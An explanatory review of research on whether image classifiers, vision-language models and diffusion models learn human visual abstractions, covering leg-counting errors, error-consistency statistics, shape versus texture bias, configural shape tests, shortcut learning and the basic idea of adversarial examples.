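# Do Recognition and Generation Models Learn the Abstractions People Use? The Evidence from Their Errors

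## What is a human abstraction, and how could an error show that a model lacks it?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. Current systems are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between these units until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Such networks now name objects, describe photographs and produce realistic pictures so well that a correct output is little evidence of how the network produced it. The network may have used something like the concept a person would use, or it may have used a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on the training data but fails where it no longer matches the concept. Because the difference shows up on unusual pictures rather than ordinary ones, researchers study characteristic errors, which are mistakes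 that recur in a predictable form across inputs.

Whether models learn human abstractions matters for safety because people state instructions and values in human concepts. A robot told to keep away from people needs the concept of a person. If it relies on a stand-in, such as an upright moving shape, it will avoid people who are walking but not someone who is lying down.

### Recognition models, vision-language models and diffusion models

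A recognition model maps an image to a label, a description or an answer. The simplest kind, the image classifier, takes in the image as a grid of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer gives a score to every label on a fixed list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one (the share of label *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels, where z_i is the score of label *i*). Training on labelled photographs raises the share of the correct label. Many of the classifiers that psychologists have compared with people are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. An image classifier of this type can only rank the labels on its list, so it cannot produce a new label or report that a picture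 shows nothing in particular.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Its core is a large language model, a network trained to continue text, and a vision encoder turns each picture into numbers that the language model can process alongside words. Developers either train the language model on text alone and add the encoder later, or train on a mixture of text and images from the start (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased*). Either way, the model learns many facts about the world from text, such as that chickens have two legs, so its answer about a picture can come from those facts as well as from the picture.

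Generative models produce new images or video resembling their training data, usually from a text prompt. Many of them are diffusion models. During training, a program repeatedly adds random noise to photographs, in amounts ranging from faint grain to pure static, and the network estimates the noise that was added. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. The prompt, encoded as numbers, is an input at every step and steers the estimate towards pictures that fit the words. The training objective measures only the accuracy of the noise estimate and includes no count of fingers or list of objects. Experiments have to determine whether the network forms such variables as it learns to estimate the noise.

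### What makes something an abstraction

An abstraction is an internal variable that keeps what matters across many cases and discards the rest. Number is a simple example. Three coins, three knocks on a door and three legs have almost nothing in common except that there are three of them.

Such a variable has three properties. First, it stays the same under irrelevant change, so three coins remain three when somebody spreads them out or paints them. Second, it recombines with other abstractions in new cases, so a person who knows what blue is and what a cube is will recognise the first blue cube they meet. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this second property systematicity. In the notation of *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025), anyone who understands *aRb*, where *a* and *b* are objects and *R*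 is a relation, must also be able to understand *bRa*. For example, someone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" can also understand "the fish ate the octopus". Robert Hadley, whose grading of systematicity Vegner and colleagues adopt, called it weak when the learner can handle new combinations of familiar words only if the words keep positions they held during training, and strong when the learner can handle words in positions they never held. A similar test of strong systematicity with pictures would be a horse sitting on a man's back, for a network that has only seen men on horses.

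The remaining mark of an abstraction is that it serves more than one task. Somebody who can count legs can also draw an animal with a given number of them, compare two animals, or notice that a leg is missing. Success on a single task is therefore weak evidence of an abstraction. In one classic test, an animal sees a pair of identical items and must choose, from two further pairs, the one whose items are also identical. For years researchers took success to mean that the animal understood "same" and "different". Michael Young and his co-workers then showed that some animals were responding to entropy, roughly how mixed a set of items is, which requires no idea of a relation.

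The abstractions at issue in vision are few:

- *Object*: a bounded thing that moves as one piece, whatever its colour.
- *Number*: how many such things there are.
- *Parts and wholes*: what a thing consists of and how the pieces join, as fingers join a palm.
- *Three-dimensional shape*, which stays constant while the outline in the picture changes with the viewpoint.
- *Spatial relation*: above, inside, behind and the like, between things of any kind.
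- *Persistence over time*: the ball that rolls behind a screen is the ball that comes out.
- *Cause and function*: what makes a thing move or holds it up, and what people use it for.

Developmental psychologists use the term core knowledge for the early-developing human notions of objects, number, space and agents. They treat these notions as basic because infants show signs of them before they could have learned them from language or schooling, and because later concepts build on them. For example, infants watching a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Babies also drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who recounts this case in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), attributes that to poor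 motor control. Psychologists still dispute how early other notions appear, and have argued for decades about when children know that hidden objects continue to exist.

Core knowledge has also shaped tests for machines. François Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a well-known set of grid puzzles, on priors meant to be close to the innate human ones. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists these priors as objectness, numerosity, and basic geometric and spatial relations. The list does not include function or how particular things such as hands are put together. Both still belong among the abstractions at issue because people rely on them constantly and generated images often get them wrong.

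### From an error to a missing abstraction

If a model computes its answer from a certain variable, changing that variable in the picture will change the answer. So if an experimenter changes the variable and the answer stays the same, the answer does not depend on it. This logic is sound, but a wrong answer can have many other causes, and excluding them requires four conditions.

1. The error is systematic. A scatter of different wrong answers may be mere noise.
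2. The error survives changes of surface, such as the size of the picture or the wording of the question, that leave the abstraction untouched.
3. People given the same task do not make it. If they do, the error may be a sign of likeness to human vision, as a shared visual illusion would be.
4. No fault of input or output accounts for it. The relevant detail has to reach the model, and the model has to be able to express the right answer.

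Experimenters can easily take the condition about people for granted. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". The habit has measurable effects. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine standard AI tests, most of them about social and moral judgement. On average, people's responses matched the official answer only 69.7% of the time, so a model that missed the other 30% might have been answering as many people do. The paper also distinguishes human-level systems, which reach human scores, from human-like ones, which also share people's uncertainties and patterns of error. Evidence from errors bears on whether a system is human-like.

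The condition about input and output rests on a distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability a test is meant to measure, and performance, what a system scores on the test. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas a monolingual English speaker who fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin does not know the language. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a 2016 paper on human cognition, gives the extreme example that an obstacle in front of someone's eyes does not show that they cannot read.

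Firestone argues that comparisons between humans and machines had largely neglected this distinction, and he proposes three ways to make them fair. One is to give machines human limits. A network receives the image file directly, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. Alterations too faint for a person to see can change a classifier's label, and many researchers took this as proof that networks see in an alien way. But when experimenters placed a model of the retina in front of the network, the alterations needed to change "cat" to "dog" became visible and dog-like, and people who saw the altered image briefly tended to call it a dog too.

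The converse remedy is to give people a machine's limits. Classifiers confidently label certain abstract patterns "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such patterns and had them choose from a short list of labels, as a classifier must. People agreed with the machine more often than chance. Where neither remedy fits, Firestone recommends adapting the task to each party. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. But those patches had been chosen by testing people, and with patches chosen by testing a network, that network's accuracy collapsed too.

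The apparent gap narrowed in those three cases, but Firestone also describes one where it did not. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine CNNs on simple line drawings. The networks readily learned to tell whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. People need six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Imposing human limits on the networks could hardly close this gap, since people do better than the networks. Both also choose between the same two labels, and nothing about the drawings favours people. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep.

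His conclusion should be limited to the networks tested. He notes that another team had found a way around the problem by changing the architecture, though an inefficient one. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later argued that feedback (connections that carry signals back to earlier layers) might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that others had thought required it. When a model fails a fair test, the failure is much stronger evidence about that model and its training than about what networks in general can learn.

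### A chicken with three legs

A VLM shown a picture of a three-legged chicken might say that it has two legs. Vo and colleagues tested for this kind of error. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals, 23 of them birds, and discarded by hand any picture in which the extra leg was unclear. They then asked five leading models from the first half of 2025, made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, how many legs each animal had. On the three-legged birds, the models were right 1.01% of the time, and four of the five were never right.

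The error is systematic. Across all the altered animals, both birds and mammals, 94.14% of the answers gave the usual number of legs. This is a prior-following error, an answer that states what is normally true of such a thing rather than what the image shows. Poor counting would have produced some fours and ones.

It also persists across the surface changes that Vo and colleagues tried. They worded the question in two ways and showed every picture at three sizes. Across all their tests, accuracy rose by less than three percentage points from the smallest size to the largest. The birds belonged to different species but all appeared in side view, so the experiment provides less evidence about changes in viewpoint or style.

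People counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 93.75% of the time when they saw a picture for two seconds, though only 16 people saw the pictures for that long. At a fifth of a second, accuracy fell to 50%, and about a third of the answers gave the usual number of legs. Hurried people therefore tended to make the same mistake as the models, and a brief glimpse is one of the machine-like limits that Firestone suggests imposing on people. They still did far better than the models, which averaged 2.12% on the same set of animals.

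That leaves faults of input and output. Output is easy to rule out, because a VLM can print any number and all five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Input is harder to rule out, because a bird's leg is thin and the encoder might lose it. To check, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers from a small open model's vision encoder. The classifier told five-legged mammals from four-legged ones 95.26% of the time, while the complete model, given the same choice, scored 49.71%, no better than chance. In that model, then, the encoder kept the information about the extra leg. Outsiders can't run this check on the commercial models, and the test used mammals rather than chickens, so for the original example this condition is probable but not proven.

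The answer "two" therefore shows only that the network's output does not depend on the number of legs in the picture. The network may still represent that number. Vegner and colleagues point out that a system that fails even a well-designed test may lack the representation, or may have it and be unable to use it. Only a demanding test of the network's internal activity can decide between these possibilities. A classifier trained on that activity to separate four legs from five may have learned what a fifth leg looks like rather than number. If it could also separate four cups from five without further training, the evidence that the network represents number would be much stronger.

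## Do recognition models fail on the same images as people?

The three-legged chicken is a single error on one kind of picture. To compare models with people more broadly, researchers show both the same images and check whether they get the same ones wrong. If a model relies on the same features as people, the images that are hard for people should also be hard for the model. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model and people miss the same images, because two observers who are each right 80% of the time may miss entirely different ones.

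### Error consistency and misclassification agreement

The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to check how far two raters agree, to right and wrong answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Show both observers the same images and mark every answer right or wrong.
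2. Find the observed agreement, which is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong.
3. Find the agreement to expect if the two sets of errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies p1 and p2, this is p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).
4. Calculate κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two observers label the same 100 images and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 images and both are wrong on 10, so they agree on 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They share 10 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if both observers made their 20 errors on the same images, 0 if their errors overlapped only as much as chance predicts, and −0.25 if none overlapped.

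*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets these values in terms of copying. If one observer copies some of the other's answers and responds independently on the rest, and the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers copied, which is 37.5% in the example.

That reading holds only when the accuracies match, because κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. Two observers must disagree on at least as many images as the difference between their scores, which limits κ regardless of how they see. If one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is always zero.

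Error consistency also does not depend on which wrong label an observer gave. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, the image counts as agreement because both are wrong. Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong label, again corrected for chance. Suppose the two observers above gave the same wrong label on six of their ten shared errors, and their general preferences for certain labels would have produced two matches. Their misclassification agreement would be (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

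People do not agree perfectly with one another on either measure, so researchers compare a model's agreement with people to the average agreement between pairs of people. This average, called the human ceiling, is the most a model can be expected to reach.

### Early convolutional networks

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared ten people with sixteen CNNs trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images included line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

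The networks agreed with one another more closely than people did, even when their designs differed. The highest κ for any pair was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from another family. The networks agreed far less with people. On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. For AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, κ with people was 0.080. CORnet-S has feedback connections, and its designers had presented it as the best current model of the primate visual system. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

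Differences in accuracy account for some of this gap. On the mixed pictures, where naming the shape counted as correct, people were right 77.5% of the time on average and ResNet-50 18%. By the formula above, κ for two observers with those scores can be at most about 0.12, even if the network succeeds only on images that the person also gets right. The measured κ of 0.068 is low, but more than half of that maximum.

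The silhouettes allow a fairer comparison, because people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and agreement between a pair with those scores could reach 0.56. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed more with people on the silhouettes, but not on the line drawings or mixed pictures. The close agreement among CNNs is easier to interpret, since their accuracies were similar.

### Larger training sets, and a comparison with children

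*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise or blur. The models differed in design and training method, and their training sets ranged from one million to about one billion images. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory.

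The best models now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the 17 image sets, and the amount of training data made the largest difference. With more training data, models also agreed more with people on errors on many of the sets, but still much less than people agreed with one another. Most models still shared their errors with one another, whether they had learned with or without labels.

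Klein and colleagues later tested the reliability of these results by repeatedly resampling the recorded answers and recalculating κ, which shows how much the value depends on the particular images used. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people. The closest model was a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. But every model's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so most small differences between models could be due to sampling error.

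The uncertainty is large because κ depends heavily on errors, which are often few. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly as wide as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers per observer and using a task on which accuracy is around 75%, and never above 90%.

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used the image generator Imagen as a classifier and found that its errors were the most human-like measured up to then, though they still matched people's errors substantially less than people's errors match each other's.

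The errors that adults share might come from years of visual experience. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. The children saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet. Many of the pictures contained random black and white dots. The youngest children were less accurate than adults, mainly because they had trouble with certain categories. On undistorted pictures, 4- to 6-year-olds recognised 36% of the clocks and adults 97%, while the two groups were almost equal on cars and aeroplanes.

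On the noisy pictures, κ averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. Young children thus tended to fail on the same ones as adults, although they knew fewer of the categories. The children had also seen fewer images than the most accurate network. Huber and colleagues estimated that even 13- to 15-year-olds had taken in 779 million, counting every pause of the eyes as a new image. The network, which was the only one with comparable accuracy on distorted pictures, had processed 7.2 billion during training. The amount of visual experience therefore seems a poor explanation for why people fail on the same pictures.

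The study tested only three adults in each experiment, and some of the κ values for pairs of observers were calculated from as few as 20 images. The averages are more reliable than the value for any single pair, and the difference between 0.361 and 0.127 is large.

### A scale of difficulty built from human accuracy

Averages over many kinds of distortion can hide where models and people differ. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.35 have no common unit, and a set of altered images may range from almost normal to unrecognisable. Machine-learning researchers usually call images out-of-distribution when they are unlike the training data, but nobody can list the images a person has "trained" on. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the degree of distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy.

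They reused 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021, with four people's answers at each level of each distortion. Accuracies near 100% bunch together, so they first converted each accuracy *a* to ln(a / (1 − a)), a scale on which the values spread out evenly. They then calculated a score for each distortion level:

Δ = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images

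On undistorted images, the mean was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced people's accuracy to 50%, a converted value of zero, would score about −7.6. Blur, noise and loss of contrast are all scored on the same scale.

A statistical clustering method divided the scores into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call regimes:

- *Reference*: undistorted or barely distorted images, on which people make few errors.
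- *Near*: moderately distorted images. People tend to fail on the same ones and often give the same wrong label, which suggests that the distorted picture itself points towards a particular wrong answer.
- *Far*: heavily distorted images. People's errors become more individual, and agreement on the wrong label falls faster than agreement on which images are hard.
- *Extreme*: images on which people only guess. Xu and colleagues leave these out of the comparison, because shared guessing carries no information about how anyone sees.

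Which categories people confused with each other depended much more on the regime than on the type of distortion, so mild blur and mild noise led to more similar mistakes than mild blur and severe blur did.

Xu and colleagues then compared 31 models from three families: CNNs, vision transformers, and models trained on captioned images (mostly versions of CLIP). A CNN applies small local filters, whereas a vision transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. For each model, they averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model matched people as closely as people matched each other.

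In the near regime, the caption-trained models and the CNNs were closer to people than the vision transformers were, although the transformers were usually more accurate on clear images. In the far regime, the caption-trained models and the transformers were about equally close to people, and both were much closer than the CNNs, whose κ with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise.

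Overall, no model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agreed with one another, mainly because the models failed on different images. But when a model and a person both mislabeled a mildly distorted image, several of the models chose the same wrong label as the person nearly as often as two people who both mislabeled an image chose the same one.

The results for families are more trustworthy than the rank of any single model, because each family contains several models and Klein and colleagues showed that individual ranks are unstable. But the results do not show that design causes the differences between families. The caption-trained models differ from the others in both training data and design, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. All the models were image classifiers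 or caption matchers, so the finding about the ceiling does not cover the large commercial VLMs.

### Perceptual grouping in 45 models

Commercial VLMs make up about half of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026). The 45 models comprise 15 image encoders, seven open VLMs and 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The subject is perceptual grouping, the way people organise separate marks into wholes, which Gestalt psychologists began to describe a century ago. Athreya and Malladi built four tasks from earlier studies of people:

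- *Silhouettes*: name the object in each of 80 black outlines, choosing from 16 categories.
- *Colour odd-one-out*: pick the least similar of three coloured marks, in 120 trials.
- *Counting colours*: say how many differently coloured groups of points a chart contains, for 40 charts.
- *Object odd-one-out*: pick the least similar of three photographed objects, in 500 trials.

A model's success on one task did little to predict its success on the others. BEiT, an image encoder, ranked first of 45 models in counting colours, with 92.5% correct, and last on silhouettes. On the object task, the best model, GPT-5.5, made the typical human choice 56.2% of the time, compared with 39% for a program that always picked the same position. When researchers repeated the test with people, the typical choice was the same 86.3% of the time. On the colour task, GPT-5.4 Pro matched people in 76.7% of trials,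 but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better than always picking the same position. If these models had a general human-like ability to group things, their results should have been more even across tasks.

Only the silhouette task allows accuracy to be compared with κ, because individual answers from ten people are available for it. People averaged 71.9% correct, and the human ceiling for κ was 0.489. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but 30 of those 34 fell below the ceiling. The table shows a selection of the models.

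| Observer | Accuracy on silhouettes | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open VLM) | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Several closed models agree with people much less than their accuracy would suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 named more silhouettes correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 but had little more than half its κ. The difference in accuracy between Sonnet 5 and people cannot explain the low κ, because two observers with accuracies of 82.5% and 71.9% could reach a κ of 0.70. Newer models do not agree with people more, either. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both had a much lower κ than Opus 4.6.

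Four closed models reached the ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. This qualifies Xu and colleagues' finding that no model comes near it, but only for one easily recognised kind of image. The test also used only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 answers Klein and colleagues recommend. GPT-5.4 Pro is counted as reaching the ceiling at 0.493 and Gemini 3 Flash as missing it at 0.482, but that difference is meaningless with so few images. Athreya and Malladi therefore treat Claude Opus 4.6's score as equal to human agreement, not above it. The difference between 0.589 and 0.319 is harder to dismiss, but it also needs to be repeated on a larger set.

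The ceiling comes from ten observers who saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second, while the models had no comparable limit. With more time, people would probably make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones, so a model that matches this ceiling matches the errors people make after a brief look.

### Shared errors without a shared mechanism

A high κ does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out that two sorting programs can follow quite different steps and still produce the same output for every list. They therefore treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

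Athreya and Malladi show that their version of κ is a rescaled covariance between a model's success on each image and the share of people who got that image right, so it measures whether the same images are hard for the model and for people. An object with an ambiguous outline is hard for almost any system to name, whatever features that system uses.

Such agreement can be misleading. The CNNs tested by Xu and colleagues agreed with people more than the vision transformers did on mildly distorted images, but that agreement almost disappeared under heavy blur. One explanation Xu and colleagues offer is that texture and shape usually go together when the distortion is mild, so a network that relies on texture can succeed and fail on much the same images as a person who relies on shape.

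Low agreement is stronger evidence, as long as the accuracies are similar and there are many images. Even then, a single pair proves little because people differ so much from each other. Among the ten people who named the silhouettes, κ between pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

κ also does not show which abstraction a model lacks. If a person counts four legs on a three-legged bird and a model counts two, their answers count as agreement under error consistency because both are wrong. Misclassification agreement would distinguish the two answers, but it would not show why the person or the model made the error.

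## Which visual features do recognition models rely on?

Error consistency shows whether a network fails on the same images as people, but not which features it relies on. To find those, experimenters alter one feature, such as the outline or the surface pattern, and record whether the network's label changes. The best-known test of this kind combines the shape of one object with the surface pattern of another.

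### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). The paper's most famous picture has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a standard CNN called it an elephant.

Style transfer produces such pictures by combining the layout of one photograph with the texture of another. A trained network processes both photographs. Its pattern of activity across positions represents the layout, and statistics about which features occur together, anywhere in the image, represent the texture. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it has the cat's layout and the elephant's texture. The test contains 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, but researchers leave out the 80 whose shape and texture belong to the same category.

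Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of pictures on which the observer names the shape's category, and N_texture is the number on which they name the texture's category. Other answers do not count. If a network names the shape on 132 pictures, the texture on 468 and something else on 600, its shape bias is 132/(132 + 468), or 22%. ResNet-50 scores about 22%, and people average 96%.

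That contrast shaped the debate about CNNs for years, but it describes networks trained only on ImageNet labels. ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer trained on four billion images, has a shape bias of 87%. VLMs are in between. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked VLMs of that time to choose among the 16 labels, and their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Newer VLMs may well score differently. Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the wording of the question. The vision encoder must therefore pass on information about both shape and texture, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't represent shape.

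The early reliance on texture still appears in small networks. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard encoders mostly relied on texture when tested on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, while encoders trained with language guidance relied more on shape.

### Was it texture?

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either shapes or textures. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* and show that the problem arises in practice. When they stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose.

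The pictures are also hard to read. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then built a new test from categories with either a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. A network's score on each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label, so ranking that label second scores 1/2. They average these scores separately for shape and texture.

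By this measure, a ResNet-50 had no preference for texture, which made up 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. Versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels, preferred shape. But the new test presents each feature on its own, so it measures whether a network can use shape and texture, not which one it uses when they conflict.

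Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed features from images instead of setting them against each other. They point out that style transfer applies the second texture to the background as well as the object, which gives a network more texture than shape to work with. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

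Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs and made several versions of each. To disrupt shape, they cut a photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall shape, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then named the objects. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

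| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when the squares were small than when the texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The smoothing left about half of the fine detail in place, so texture probably matters more than this result suggests. The comparison between the two ResNet-50s is more reliable. They have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training.

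### Outlines and the arrangement of parts

A network that relies mainly on shape might recognise a cat from the curve of an ear, or from the way ears, back, legs and tail fit together. Only the second method requires anything like the abstraction of parts and wholes.

Baker, Lu and colleagues tested the roles of overall shape and local edges separately in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). Rearranging the parts of silhouettes reduced people's accuracy far more than the networks'. When the silhouettes kept their overall shape but were given jagged edges, the networks were affected far more than people. Baker and Elder (2022) later cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This made the objects harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks tested.

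Shuffled photographs can't establish which features models rely on, because people in the study by Burgert and colleagues named nearly all the objects even after a 3×3 shuffle. One square with an eye and some fur is often enough to identify an animal. The flipped silhouettes are also an imperfect test, because flipping half of a symmetrical shape leaves it unchanged.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so a model can tell the two pictures apart only by how the pieces are arranged. To make each pair, a diffusion model estimates the noise separately for each arrangement at every denoising step, and the program combines the two estimates.

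A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both objects correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. The best of 86 models scored nearly as well as people. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A supervised vision transformer scored 23.6%, while a transformer of the same size from the SigLIP family, which learns to match images with text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement.

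Shape bias is not a good guide to the configural score either. Training on pictures with randomly changed textures raised shape bias sharply but had little or no effect on the configural score. Preventing a network from relying on texture evidently does not make it learn how parts fit together.

A network might instead rely on the seams, where neighbouring pieces form a new local pattern. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, which can only combine information within small patches of an image. BagNets recognise many ordinary photographs but scored at most 5.5% on this test, so the seams alone are not enough.

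Doshi and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2's attention, the mechanism that passes information between patches in a vision transformer. When they let each patch draw only on patches one or two steps away, the configural score fell sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. When they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones, the score hardly changed. These results are better evidence than a correct label alone that the model uses arrangement, because they show which connections its answer depends on. However, the test covers whole objects, and a network could pass it without representing how many parts an object has or what each part is for.

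### Why training permits shortcuts

Training penalizes a classifier by −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label. The penalty depends only on p, so if two features predict the label equally well in the training photographs, relying on either lowers the penalty by the same amount, even if a person would consider only one of them relevant.

Suppose 95 of every 100 training photographs of cows show grass, and no other animal in the set appears on grass. A network that detects grass labels those 95 correctly. Learning a feature of the cow itself would improve its labels only on the other five, and it may memorise those instead. More photographs from the same source would not help much, because most of them would also show grass. The error appears when the network has to label a photograph of a cow on a beach.

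In shortcut learning, a model relies on features that predict the right label in training but can fail elsewhere. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins gives the example of a hairless Sphynx cat that a vision system mistakes for an elephant because of its skin. She says that people learn to connect an elephant's appearance with its size, its habitat and other animals, while training on labels is narrower. A classifier can do well in training without any of those connections. In medicine, a network may learn to associate the source of a scan with a disease, which works until a hospital with different equipment uses the network.

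On this account, networks should rely on whatever predicts the labels in their training data, and Burgert and colleagues found evidence for this. When they trained the same architecture on different kinds of images, networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite images on texture. Texture is a reasonable guide to farmland seen from above, so whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the concept the network is supposed to learn.

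### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to change the label a classifier gives it. To make one, a program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the score of a chosen wrong label. It then shifts every pixel in the direction that raises that score, but by so little that the picture looks the same to a person.

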